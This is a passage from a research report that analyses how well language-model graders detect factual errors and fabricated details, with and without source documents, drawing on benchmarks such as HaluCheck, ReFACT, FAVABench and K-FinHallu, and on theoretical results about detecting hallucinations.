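Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, allowed "uncertain" as an answer. Two parts of their benchmark, HaluCheck, are relevant here. The first mixes real passages and answers with versions in which a model altered some of the facts. The second has 500 English and 500 Chinese encyclopedia-style passages about subjects that don't exist. One passage describes how the Kingdom of Virell established ceremonies for the lunar cycles in 1873, under an ancient sect called the Order of Selvath.

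They tested 14 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. On the invented subjects, they counted an "uncertain" answer as half a catch:

recall = (flagged + ½ × uncertain) ÷ all inventions

A grader that answered "uncertain" every time would score 50%. To find the share that a grader flagged outright, subtract half its uncertain rate from its recall. For Gemini 3.1 Pro in English, that is 53.4 − 46.6 = 6.8%. The same calculation for some of the other models gives these results:

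| Grader | Flagged | Uncertain | Accepted | Reported recall | Accuracy on real and altered passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.8% | 93.2% | 0% | 53.4% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.0% | 92.0% | 0% | 54.0% | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 57.8% | 42.2% | 0% | 78.9% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 93.4% | 6.6% | 0% | 96.7% | 65.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 94.8% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 95.9% | 53.8% |

Neither GPT-5 Mini nor Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted a single invented passage. GPT-5 Mini's recall is 43 points higher because it flagged more of them, while Gemini more often marked them as uncertain. If a developer blocks only the answers that a grader flags, 93% of the invented passages would get past Gemini, but none would if a person also reviews the uncertain ones.

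Qiu and colleagues suggest that stronger models are better at knowing what they don't know. That may be true, but the prompt could also have produced the pattern. The prompt includes a worked example about an obscure regional novelist and a literary prize, for which the correct response is "uncertain". The passages about invented subjects look a lot like this example, so a grader that followed it closely would hedge on them too. Hedging also wasn't limited to the strongest models. Qwen3 30B, which is much smaller, answered "uncertain" on 91.4% of the English passages about invented subjects.

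The results also depended on language. In Chinese, Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 53.4% of the fabrications and was uncertain about 44.6%. Llama 3.3 70B accepted 0.6% of the fabrications in English but 21.6% of those in Chinese.

HaluCheck doesn't include passages about real subjects as obscure as the Kingdom of Virell, so it can't show how often these graders would reject something true. This matters most for Qwen3 8B, which flagged more English inventions than any other model but barely beat guessing on the mixture of real and altered passages, so it may flag almost anything. GPT-5 Mini doesn't flag everything, since it answered "uncertain" on 56% of that mixture, but it might still reject an obscure truth. In one example from *CREATE* (2026), a model described a real but little-known doctoral student as possibly fabricated because it could recall no public record of him.

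The altered passages don't cleanly separate factual errors from fabrications either. Average recall across the models was 87.5% for Qiu and colleagues' obvious alterations, 76.7% for moderate ones and 81.6% for subtle ones, again with half credit for "uncertain". Oddly, subtle alterations were easier to catch than moderate ones.

One of the subtle passages, about the song "There! I've Said It Again", suggests why. It has five small changes, including a different songwriter and a catalogue number that is off by one. It also has an invented citation to a 1946 issue of *Variety*, which supposedly credited the song's success to its unusual modulation. A grader that flags this passage might have noticed a changed fact or doubted the citation, and recall for the whole group can't show which.

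Qiu and colleagues also tried three ways to improve detection. They tested five Qwen3 models with and without thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. Thinking helped with the altered passages. For example, when a passage said that Samsung's televisions ran webOS, the model's reasoning identified webOS as LG's system and Tizen as Samsung's.

A model has no facts to remember about an invented subject. Thinking still raised recall on these subjects and made "uncertain" answers rarer. But an "uncertain" answer earns half credit and a "flagged" answer earns full credit, so recall rises when a model switches from "uncertain" to "flagged", even if it has learned nothing new about the passage. Without obscure but real subjects for comparison, we can't tell whether the extra confidence was justified.

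Web search generally helped more than thinking did. The weaker Qwen3 models gained the most, though they could still do worse than the best models without search. Fine-tuning two of these models on 5,000 HaluCheck examples at a time also improved their results on HaluCheck, but on outside benchmarks they improved on Chinese text and got worse on English text. The results of Xu and colleagues' detector may also not hold on other data, since its best ones come from a test set made the same way as its training data.

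HaluCheck's ranking of models seems to hold for errors that nobody planted. Across the 14 models, accuracy on the English passages had a correlation of 0.95 with accuracy on natural hallucinations from other datasets. This supports using HaluCheck to choose a grader. Its ranking of error types may not hold for natural errors, however, and the contrast between HADTest and FAVABench is a reason to doubt that it would.

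### Plausible mistakes in science answers

Factual errors can also be subtle. In *ReFACT*, Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2026) tested graders on false science answers that sound right to a non-expert. They call this "confabulation", but most of their examples are factual errors as this report uses the term, because scientific evidence contradicts them.

The researchers started with highly rated answers from r/AskScience, a strictly moderated forum on Reddit. They then used Gemma 2 27B to alter each answer by negating a factual sentence or replacing a technical term. In one example, "your DNA" became "your RNA" in a sentence about what gets copied incorrectly when cells replicate. Annotators kept an altered answer if it was coherent, relevant and false. According to the 2025 preprint, at least two of three annotators had to approve it. This produced 1,001 pairs of answers, 527 with a negation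 and 474 with a replaced term.

Some of the replacements may be fabrications. One of the examples in the prompt that asks for new terms replaces "driplines", the boundaries beyond which an atomic nucleus falls apart, with "stabilitylines". The results don't separate made-up terms like this from real terms used in the wrong place.

Wang and colleagues showed the graders each answer separately, with its question but no source. Every altered answer had its original as a control, so simple accuracy equals balanced accuracy here. The nine models, the newest of them from 2025, scored between 0.49 and 0.71. The false-alarm rates below follow from the published accuracy and recall:

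| Grader | Altered answers caught | Original answers flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 75% | about 33% | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | 66% | about 32% | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90% | about 56% | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o mini | 41% | about 17% | 0.62 |

Llama 3.3 70B had high recall, but it also flagged more than half of the correct answers and was no more accurate than GPT-4o. Three of the smallest models scored between 0.49 and 0.52, about the same as guessing.

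In a second test, the graders saw both versions together and had to choose the false one. Wang and colleagues conclude that this was harder, citing a drop in GPT-4o's F1 from 0.67 to 0.53. Its accuracy fell less, from 0.67 to 0.60. The F1 scores may not be comparable between the two tests, since Gemma 3 12B's accuracy rose from 0.65 to 0.71 while its F1 fell from 0.63 to 0.48. Measured by accuracy, six of the nine models did worse when they saw both answers, and three did slightly or clearly better. A habit of choosing whichever answer comes first could explain some of the losses.

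In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that graders did much better at a similar choice. Seven graders, again including GPT-4o, compared a correct answer with one that contained a fabrication, a reversal of logic, an overclaim or an omission. Most of them chose correctly more than 90% of the time in most conditions. The task may have been easier partly because the questions came from well-known exams and benchmarks, and partly because GPT-4o wrote the flawed answers as new text, so they could differ from the correct ones by more than a word or a sentence.

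The graders' performance varied much more on harder pairs. Li and colleagues selected 245 comparisons that at least one grader had got wrong, and on the fabrications among them the best and worst graders were 80 points apart. Their study has no separate category for plain factual errors, so it can't show whether those or fabrications are easier to catch. A forced choice also guarantees that one of the answers is worse, and there is no such guarantee when a grader checks a single answer.

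A grader can notice that something is wrong without finding the mistake. When Wang and colleagues told graders that an answer contained an error and asked them to mark it, GPT-4o found 66% of the negated sentences but only 47% of the replaced terms. The comparison slightly favors negated sentences, because a sentence is a bigger target than a phrase. In an example from Belikova and Rykov, the same marking scores anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on the units in the answer key and the matching metric.

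Wang and colleagues also examined 5,826 wrong markings and found that 61% had no connection in meaning to the real error. The models often marked a prominent technical term or a name instead. In the example about cell replication, a grader might mark some other biological term instead of "RNA". The grader could then be right that the answer contains an error but wrong about what the error is, and its pass-or-fail verdict would still count as a catch.

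This bias toward prominent terms seems to weaken as models get larger, although the paper describes it as unaffected by size. In the paper's results for the Gemma 3 models, the share of unrelated markings fell from 67% for the smallest to 52% for the largest, so larger models still made the mistake often.

Newer models have trouble locating errors too. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, studied corrections printed in newspapers and planted similar mistakes in other texts. GPT-5.4 reached a word-level F1 of only 52% at marking the wrong words.

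### An invented thing or an invented detail

Blind graders seem to suspect an invented thing, such as the Sapphire Lattice, much more readily than an invented claim about something real, such as a made-up remark by a real politician. Xu and colleagues' detector correctly labelled 74% of the invented things and 55% of the invented claims about real ones. In FAVABench, GPT-6 Sol caught 71% of the passages with invented things, compared with 54% of those whose fabrications were only unverifiable or subjective claims. The three decision models for which Liu and colleagues give this breakdown showed the same pattern. In HaluCheck, where the whole subject was invented, no model accepted more than 7% of the English passages.

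These comparisons all point in the same direction, but each has a flaw. Xu's has few cases, and FAVABench's second group includes opinions, which a grader may be right to pass. HaluCheck has no matching set of passages about real things that are accurate except for one invented detail. The comparisons also measure suspicion, which a grader can have without recognising that something is invented.

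It is less clear whether graders catch an invented detail about a real subject more often than a wrong date. Xu's detector did better on invented details than on either kind of factual error. On FAVABench, GPT-6 Sol caught fewer unverifiable or subjective claims than factual errors, but it also wrongly flagged sound passages much more often when looking for factual errors.

The sentence about Alexander Geddie and his gloves has features of both kinds. A version that said only that the Prince borrowed a pair of gloves against the wind would be just as invented, but this evidence suggests that a blind grader would be less likely to flag it, because it contains no unfamiliar name to doubt.

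## Why can a grader reject inventions without recognising them?

If a blind grader has learned that the Forth Bridge opened in 1890, it can detect that 1893 is wrong. It has probably learned nothing that contradicts the detail about Alexander Geddie and his gloves, but the name may be unfamiliar, and that alone can make a grader more likely to treat the detail as invented. The launch *Dolphin* was real, but its name may be just as unfamiliar.

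A grader can therefore detect wrong answers when they conflict with what it has learned, but both inventions and obscure truths may simply be unfamiliar to it. If it rejects unfamiliar details, it can reject almost every invention without being able to distinguish invented details from true ones.

### Measuring conflict

Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026), in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, measured conflict directly in three small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. They wanted to stop a model that keeps learning from its users from absorbing lies. For each claim, they gave the model the start of the sentence and compared the claimed ending with the ending that the model itself preferred:

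gap = surprise at the claimed ending − surprise at the model's own ending

Surprise here is the average negative log-probability per token. If both endings are one token long, a gap of 6 means the model gives the claimed ending about 1/400 the probability of its own. Metales and Grabenheinrich flagged every claim with a gap of at least 6.

Among claims about facts the models knew, this rule flagged 71% to 81% of the false ones and 17% to 20% of the true ones, depending on the model. Balanced accuracy was therefore between 0.76 and 0.82.

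The gap was useless for claims about invented people. The experimenters made up 120 people and assigned each a birthplace, a profession and three other attributes, which counted as the truth. A lie was a claim with a different value for an attribute. The AUC, which is the chance that a random lie had a larger gap than a random truth, was 0.49 or 0.50 in all three models. Guessing would give 0.5.

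True claims can conflict with a model's knowledge too. Metales and Grabenheinrich also tested updates, which contradict that knowledge but count as true in the experiment, much as a new office holder makes an old answer wrong. The rule flagged 67% to 84% of these updates, about the same as for lies. A grader with outdated knowledge may reject a correct answer for the same reason.

### How models represent unfamiliar names

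In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features. They found some features that respond to known players, films, songs and cities, and others that respond to unknown ones. "Michael Joordan" activates an unknown-entity feature, as does a made-up basketball player called Wilson Brown.

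These features affect what the model does. When researchers artificially increased the unknown-entity feature, the smallest Gemma 2 model refused nearly every question about a set of unknown entities, and it could even refuse to answer about a famous player. Increasing the known-entity feature could make it invent facts about Wilson Brown.

However, an entity classed as "unknown" can be real. Ferrando and colleagues used the label for any entity about which the model got every tested fact wrong. They also tested 283 real songs released after the models' training data ended, and the unknown-entity features were more active on these titles too. The features seem to track whether the model can recall facts about something, so a model that can't recall any facts about the *Dolphin* or Geddie might represent both as unknown.

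Some evidence suggests that models can do better than this. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) collected 1,200 real Polish people and places of varying popularity and 240 invented ones, with names of similar length in tokens. Brzezinka then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell them apart before the model began its answer. In the largest model from each of four families, the probe's AUC was between 0.86 and 0.93. A classifier given only the spelling reached 0.79, so spelling explains much of the result but probably not all of it.

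The probe isn't a blind grader, though, because it learned from labelled examples of real and invented names. The same procedure produced the invented names for both training and testing. The real names also included famous ones, which are easier to tell from inventions than obscure ones. An invented claim about a real person contains no invented name for a probe to find.

Models also make little use of this information when they answer. Three of Brzezinka's four models never refused a question, even about an invented person. In a separate test, the fourth, Gemma 4 12B, refused to answer for 64% of invented athletes, but also for 81% of obscure real ones. Using refusals to flag inventions would give a balanced accuracy of 0.42, though with 42 athletes in each group, the difference from 0.5 could be due to chance.

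A wrong answer about a familiar name can be hard to detect. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) examines the mistakes two models made when completing simple factual sentences. A model might write that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because it strongly associates him with the city. If it writes that the unknown Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, the answer is more likely a guess.

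To sort such mistakes, Cheang and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the person's name and measured how much the model's prediction changed. If it changed more than it did on average for correct answers, they attributed the mistake to an association. They then trained probes to distinguish mistakes from correct answers in Llama 3 8B:

| Detection method | AUC, mistakes without a strong association | AUC, mistakes from an association |
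|---|---|---|
| Probes of internal activity | 0.91–0.93 | 0.58–0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

They conclude that internal activity mainly reflects whether a model is recalling something, not whether the result is true. The last row is also a reason to be cautious about the high scores. Page views contain no information about the answer, yet they separate guesses from correct answers almost as well as the probes do, because the model is usually wrong about obscure subjects. A detector could get a good score by flagging everything about obscure people, including the few correct answers.

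These experiments test models that answer questions, so they don't show directly how a grader treats somebody else's text. But a grader that shares the association between Obama and Chicago might accept the claim because it recognises the name and detects no conflict.

### Why stricter grading does not help

Suppose that a set of fabrications and a set of obscure truths look the same to a grader, so that any impression it could form is equally common in both. Whatever rule it uses to turn impressions into verdicts, it will flag the same share of each set. If it flags a share *r* of the fabrications, it also flags a share *r* of the truths, and

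balanced accuracy = (*r* + (1 − *r*)) ÷ 2 = 0.5

The result doesn't depend on *r*. A strict grader might flag 95% of both sets and a lenient one 5% of both, but neither can tell the two sets apart.

The smallest model tested by Metales and Grabenheinrich behaves in almost exactly this way when the threshold for a flag changes. Both balanced accuracies in this table use the true claims about invented people as the sound items:

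| Gap needed for a flag | Lies about invented people flagged | Truths about invented people flagged | Balanced accuracy | Lies about known facts flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46% | 42% | 0.52 | 92% | 0.75 |
| 6 | 29% | 27% | 0.51 | 76% | 0.75 |
| 8 | 14% | 14% | 0.50 | 54% | 0.70 |

Lowering the threshold from 8 to 4 more than triples recall on lies about invented people, but it also triples false alarms, and precision doesn't improve. If one in ten unfamiliar details is invented, about one in ten of the grader's flags on such details will be correct, however strict the grader is.

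The limit applies only when the true details are as unfamiliar to the grader as the fabrications. If 80% of the true details in a test are familiar, and the grader flags none of those but 70% of everything unfamiliar, its recall is 0.70 and its false-alarm rate is 0.14. Its balanced accuracy is then 0.78, even though it is guessing whenever a detail is unfamiliar. This is an advantage in practice if most true details in the answers it will grade are also familiar.

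### Inventions that give themselves away

Many fabrications can be distinguished from obscure truths. Some contain an implausible detail that conflicts with something the grader knows, just as a wrong date does. If Geddie had lent the Prince nylon gloves, a grader who knew nothing about Geddie could still object that nobody had nylon in 1890. An answer can also contradict itself, for example with a later statement that the Prince had refused all offers of gloves.

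Writing habits can also be a clue, because a model may favour certain kinds of names or neat stories when it invents details. The spelling classifier in Brzezinka's study found such a pattern without any knowledge of Poland. This clue is unreliable, because another writer may have different habits and real names sometimes fit the pattern.

Finally, a grader may have partial knowledge. It might fail to recall that the Prince boarded the *Dolphin*, but it might have encountered a mention of a boat of that name at the Forth Bridge works and so rate the sentence slightly more plausible than the one about Geddie. Even a weak clue like this raises the best possible balanced accuracy, which is 0.5 plus half the largest difference any rule can achieve between the rates at which it flags fabrications and equally obscure truths. If the best rule flags 70% of the fabrications and 50% of the truths,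 its balanced accuracy is 0.60.

We therefore need experiments to measure how far above 0.5 real graders score. The result will depend on who writes the inventions and what the grader has read.

### Claims about invented people

Two experiments removed nearly all of these clues. Metales and Grabenheinrich measured conflict and also asked two language models, phi4 and Llama 3.2, to judge claims about the invented people. The prompt described each grader as a "strict fact-checker" and required a verdict of true or false.

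| Claim, with no source | Accepted by phi4 | Accepted by Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lie about an invented person | 0.5% | 0% |
| True fact about an invented person | 0% | 0% |
| Lie about a known fact | 5.9% | 4.0% |

Both graders had very high recall on fabrications, slightly higher than on wrong answers, but they also rejected every true fact about the same people. Their balanced accuracy on these claims was therefore 0.50. The graders needed outside evidence, and both accepted most of the true facts that came with a trusted source. We can't calculate balanced accuracy for lies about known facts, because the graders didn't judge ordinary true claims about those facts.

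The strict prompt may have encouraged the graders to reject everything, but a more lenient grader wouldn't necessarily do better. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* shows what happens when graders become more willing to accept claims about invented people. Without any supporting report, four graders accepted at most 1% of the lies. The experimenters then added short news reports from invented outlets that repeated each claim. They did this for lies and truths alike, so the reports were no evidence that a claim was true.

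| Grader | Lies accepted with one report | Three copies, three outlets | Ten copies | Three copies, one outlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 44% | 0% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 50% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 61% |

Showing three identical reports instead of one changed Llama's verdict from false to true on 52 of the 80 lies and phi4's on 55, and neither grader changed any verdict from true to false. For the Gemini models, the increase in true verdicts could be due to chance, and Flash had little room for an increase. Llama was persuaded only when the copies seemed to come from different outlets. Telling the two smaller graders, Llama and phi4, that all the reports were reprints of one wire story made no significant difference.

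Graders accepted truths about as often as lies, so phi4's balanced accuracy must have stayed close to 0.5 even as its recall on lies fell from at least 99% with no report to 10% with three copies. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead accepted no lies and no truths once it was told that the reports shared one source.

When the prompt allowed "unsure", phi4 gave that answer for 68% of lies with one report and called none of them false. With three copies of the report, it accepted 96% as true and was unsure about only 4%. Its initial uncertainty was reasonable, and the extra copies added no evidence that would justify reducing it.

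These experiments show clearly how a grader behaves when it has no way to know the answer, but not how often that happens with real text. The experimenters drew lies and truths from the same lists of values. In real text, models' fabrications follow patterns and obscure truths have left traces somewhere, so a grader that doesn't know the answer may have slightly more evidence to use.

### What theory adds

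A related theoretical paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), connects a model's tendency to generate errors with its ability to classify statements as valid.

They divide all plausible texts into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors, and assume that the training data contain only valid texts. Their classification test draws half its items from the training distribution and half uniformly at random from *E*. The model isn't asked for a verdict. A text counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1 ÷ |*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. They prove that

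generation error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*| ÷ |*E*| − δ

The term δ measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model's texts and texts from the training distribution fall above the threshold.

The proof only requires counting the classifier's mistakes. Twice its misclassification rate equals the share of training text below the threshold plus the share of *E* above it. Each error above the threshold has a probability greater than 1 ÷ |*E*|, so the share of *E* above the threshold is at most the probability that the model generates one of those errors. The share of training text below the threshold is at most δ plus the probability that the model generates a text below it. That text is either an error or valid, and all the valid texts below the threshold have a combined probability of at most |*V*| ÷ |*E*|. Adding these limits gives the inequality.

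A second version covers answers to questions and uses the largest number of valid answers to any question and the smallest number of wrong ones. A birthday question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates. If the misclassification rate is 20% and δ is 0.02, the model must give a wrong date at least 0.40 − 2/364 − 0.02, or about 37%, of the time.

Kalai and colleagues also consider facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training. The name of the Prince's launch is similar, since nobody could work it out from the day's other events.

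The inequality applies to any model, but it is most informative about a model that has just finished initial training, because the usual training objective tends to keep δ small. Later training can make δ larger, and a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. Poor classification implies errors in generation, but a model can classify well and still generate errors.

We can conclude even less from it about graders. A grader gives its verdict in response to a prompt, and that verdict may not match the result of applying a threshold to the grader's own probabilities. The errors it reads are also ones that some model gave enough probability to generate, and these are probably harder to catch than errors drawn at random.

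Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, study detection using a list of possible worlds, each with its own set of true statements. The detector isn't told which world is the real one. It receives true statements one at a time, can check whether a language model might produce a given statement, and must determine whether the model ever produces a false one. It may change its verdict, but it succeeds only if the verdict eventually becomes correct and stays correct.

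A detector can provably detect inventions from true examples alone exactly when it could also work out which of a collection of possible worlds it is in. Earlier work in learning theory showed that identifying the world in this way is impossible for most collections.

A standard example from that theory shows why. Number some statements 1, 2, 3 and so on. In one world they are all true, and in each of the others only the first so many are. The language model can produce all of them. If the detector sees statements 1 to 50 repeated for long enough, it must conclude that the rest are false and that the model hallucinates. Then statement 51 appears, and the same thing can happen again, so the verdict may never settle. (The paper uses multiples of whole numbers as its example of an impossible case, but this is a mistake. The smallest number that appears eventually identifies the set. The theorem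 itself isn't affected.)

Detection becomes possible for every such collection if the detector is also given false statements labelled as false. The detector then checks whether the model can produce any of them. Karbasi and colleagues take this as support for training with expert feedback, but the assumption is generous because every false statement must eventually appear with its label, and they set no limit on how long that takes.

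The impossibility result also concerns everything a model could ever produce, whereas for a single claim, true examples are enough. The detector can label the claim false until it appears among the true statements. A true claim will eventually appear there, and a false one was labelled correctly from the start. In the meantime, this detector rejects every true claim that hasn't yet appeared, much as phi4 and Llama 3.2 rejected the invented people.

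Neither paper proves that a grader with search must fail or that it will succeed. Kalai and colleagues' inequality also covers models that search, but search might reduce both the misclassification rate and the errors. Their result about birthdays assumes that a model learns only from its training examples. They warn that if the scoring gives no credit for "I don't know", search won't stop a model from guessing when it finds nothing. Karbasi and colleagues' detector has to wait for examples in an order somebody else chooses, whereas a grader with search could look for the *Dolphin* and find the local account straight away. Their theory doesn't cover what the grader should conclude when it looks for Geddie and finds nothing.

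## How does a source document change the comparison?

A grader with a source document can find errors by comparing an answer with it, without knowing anything about the subject. Given Network Rail's short history of the Forth Bridge, the grader could correct the year 1893 and flag the sentence about Alexander Geddie as unsupported.

Rejecting 1893 is easier than rejecting Geddie, because the grader needs only one sentence that conflicts with the date. To reject Geddie, it needs the whole source and has to read it carefully enough to establish that he is never mentioned. A grader that overlooks the sentence about 1890 might accept 1893 or call it merely unsupported, and one that overlooks the sentence about the last rivet might flag a detail that the source confirms.

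Whether a flag is a false alarm still depends on the task. A grader should flag the launch *Dolphin*, which is real but absent from the page, when checking a summary of the page, but not when checking an answer to an open question. Most tests with a source only measure whether graders can tell if the source supports each claim, so they can't show whether a grader could distinguish a real detail missing from the source, like the *Dolphin*, from Geddie.

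### The same graders with and without a source

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, three researchers at the company Hosho measured the effect of a source by giving graders the same material with and without it, keeping the rest of the prompt the same. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on three public datasets. Some of the recall figures are calculated from the published false-alarm rates and balanced accuracies.

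| Material | Without source: caught / false alarms | Balanced accuracy | With source: caught / false alarms | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 claims about documents | 58% / 43% | 0.575 | 74% / 15% | 0.795 |
| Sentences from news summaries | 93% / 80% | 0.565 | 84% / 31% | 0.769 |
| Short answers to questions | 83% / 54% | 0.645 | 85% / 15% | 0.852 |

Giving the grader the source sharply reduced false alarms in all three cases, but the effect on recall was mixed. Without the article, the grader flagged most sentences in the news summaries, whether correct or faulty. With it, the grader stopped flagging many correct sentences but missed slightly more of the faulty ones.

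A more expensive grader didn't make up for a missing source document. The researchers also tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on the 1,100 claims. The three graders, including Gemini, had balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much per token as Gemini, but Opus without the document scored well below even the weakest grader with it. Three graders are too few to establish a limit for stronger models, and the researchers abandoned a test of a fourth because of its cost.

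The comparison is also somewhat unfair to blind graders. The correct verdict depends on whether the document supports the claim, so a blind grader gets no credit for accepting a true claim that the document doesn't mention. Its low score therefore doesn't measure how well it can tell true claims from false ones.

A grader can't detect some errors without the source, however much it knows. In one example, a user asked about the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, and the system answered that it couldn't tell from the retrieved passages. Without seeing those passages, the grader found nothing wrong in three attempts. When given them, it pointed out that one included a price range per square foot.

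The paper's main results combine contradictions with baseless additions. A chart shows recall by error type for one dataset, but the paper doesn't discuss how the types compare. The paper also sorts 49 categories of error by where the evidence for them lies. On average, providing the source raised recall by 21 points when the evidence was entirely outside the answer and lowered recall by 10 points when the evidence was entirely within the answer. Both 1893 and Geddie need outside evidence, so these averages don't show which of the two errors the source helps more to detect.

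In another experiment, researchers replaced the correct passages with passages for a different question. The wrong passages raised recall from 61% with no source to 76%, but they also raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. With the correct passages, recall was 92% and false alarms fell to 7.5. A grader given the history of a different bridge could flag Geddie in the same way, because it would find no support for anything in the answer.

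The grader needed little of the correct source. When given only the three sentences nearest to each claim, 11% of the text, it kept 98% of its recall and raised slightly more false alarms. Removing those sentences from the full source nearly tripled the false alarms, presumably because the text supporting correct claims was missing. Numbering the source sentences and requiring a citation for each complaint reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer and hardly changed recall.

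How much the source improves recall depends partly on how recall is scored. On a set of answers with errors marked by people, a second model decided whether each of the grader's complaints described a marked error. By this method, recall was 65% without the source and 91% with it. By a stricter method based on overlapping quotations, recall was 95% without the source and 92% with it. The grader without the source scored high by the stricter method because it quoted so much of each answer that it usually included the error. Scores based on human labels for each claim, like those for the 1,100 claims, avoid this problem.

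The researchers wrote down 83 predictions in advance and tested 81 of them. Only 32 met the standard the researchers had set, although 50 went in the expected direction. Outsiders can't confirm when they made the predictions, because the records were in a private repository. Most of the failed predictions were about a theory of how graders regulate other systems, while the main predictions about blind and informed graders held up. The datasets are public, so other researchers can repeat the tests.

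False alarms can do harm when a system acts on them. In a further experiment, Llama 3.1 8B revised its answers to 300 questions after receiving a grader's report. Accuracy fell from 77% to 73% with a blind Gemini grader and rose to 78% with an informed one. Telling the model to revise without giving it a report reduced accuracy to 74%, so the blind reports may have done no more harm than the instruction to revise. Reports from an informed Claude Haiku 4.5 raised accuracy by about 16 points.

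### Having a source and using it

A grader can fail to use a source document it has been given. On correct and hallucinated summaries of long documents, giving Gemini the source raised its balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* attributes this small gain to the length of the documents.

The grader must also recognise a supported claim when it is worded differently from the source. The researchers built a second checker from a small model that only judges whether one text follows from another. On answers based on retrieved passages, this checker matched Gemini's recall and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. On summaries, which paraphrase more, it flagged 96% of hallucinated summaries and 92% of correct ones.

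*Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) also found that graders had more trouble with summaries. Its benchmark, ContextualJudgeBench, gives the grader a source and two answers, and the grader has to choose the one more faithful to the source. In one example, the worse answer adds an unsupported claim about a basketball team's future draft pick. A grader gets credit only if it chooses correctly with the answers shown in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

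| Grader | Answers to questions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 84% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 51% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 48% |
| MiniCheck 7B | 83% | 70% |

The sources for the summaries were about four times as long on average as those for the question pairs, which may partly explain the lower scores. The differences between paired summaries may also be subtler, because those pairs came from existing human ratings, whereas models wrote deliberately inconsistent answers for many of the question pairs.

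MiniCheck, a specialised detector, scores each answer separately, so the order of the answers can't affect its choice and guessing would score 50%. Its advantage is therefore smaller than the table suggests. The benchmark also doesn't distinguish contradictions from unsupported additions.

### Contradictions and additions compared

In *K-FinHallu*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) distinguish contradictions from "unverifiable" errors. They had a model write conversations about Korean financial documents, then had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash plant errors in the assistant's replies. The contradictions changed details such as a number, a financial term or a qualifier like "minimum". The unverifiable errors added either an opinion or an invented procedure, exception or clause of fewer than five words. People reviewed all the planted errors in the test set.

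The graders saw the conversation and ten retrieved passages, and had to decide whether the reply was faithful to them. The false-alarm rates in this table follow from the published accuracy and recall:

| Grader | Contradictions caught: GPT-4o's / Gemini's | Additions caught: GPT-4o's / Gemini's | Faithful replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84% / 85% | 77% / 62% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% / 87% | 87% / 69% | 11% |
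| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% / 84% | 82% / 59% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 71% / 72% | 59% / 64% | 35% |
| Qwen3 32B | 65% / 73% | 59% / 36% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% / 97% | 97% / 92% | 88% |

Nine of the twelve graders in the study caught contradictions more often than additions in both sets of edits. Llama 3.1 8B was one of the exceptions, but it flagged almost everything. False alarms can't reverse the ranking, because the same faithful replies serve as controls for both types of error. But the size of the gap is uncertain for any single grader, because there were only 78 additions.

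Xu, Hu and colleagues found the opposite with their *HAD* detector, which remained much better at labelling fabrications even after they gave it text from Wikipedia. One explanation is that a changed number conflicts with a particular passage, while a grader can notice an invented exception only by checking that none of the ten passages contains it. The additions were also very short and on topic, so they may have been easier to overlook than a new sentence about a named riveter.

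In another test, graders had to name the type of error. GPT-5 labelled 20 of 158 contradictions "unverifiable" but only 4 of 78 additions "contradictory". We would expect this if it sometimes detected that a claim lacked support but missed the passage that contradicted it.

In Cho and colleagues' field test of a financial chatbot, experts confirmed 224 hallucinations, including 73 fabricated details and 22 wrong numbers. A grader that mainly catches wrong numbers would therefore miss one of the chatbot's most frequent problems.

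Tan, Huang and Wu (2025) got a less consistent result in *FRED*. They tested graders on answers about company finances and on general passages from data that Mishra and colleagues had created. Both kinds of text contained planted errors, and the graders had to mark each error and name its type.

| Grader and text | Type of error | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, general | Entity | 23% | 68% | 34 |
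| GPT-4.1 mini, general | Invented | 68% | 40% | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, general | Unverifiable | 93% | 23% | 37 |
| o3, general | Entity | 65% | 70% | 67 |
| o3, general | Invented | 77% | 69% | 73 |
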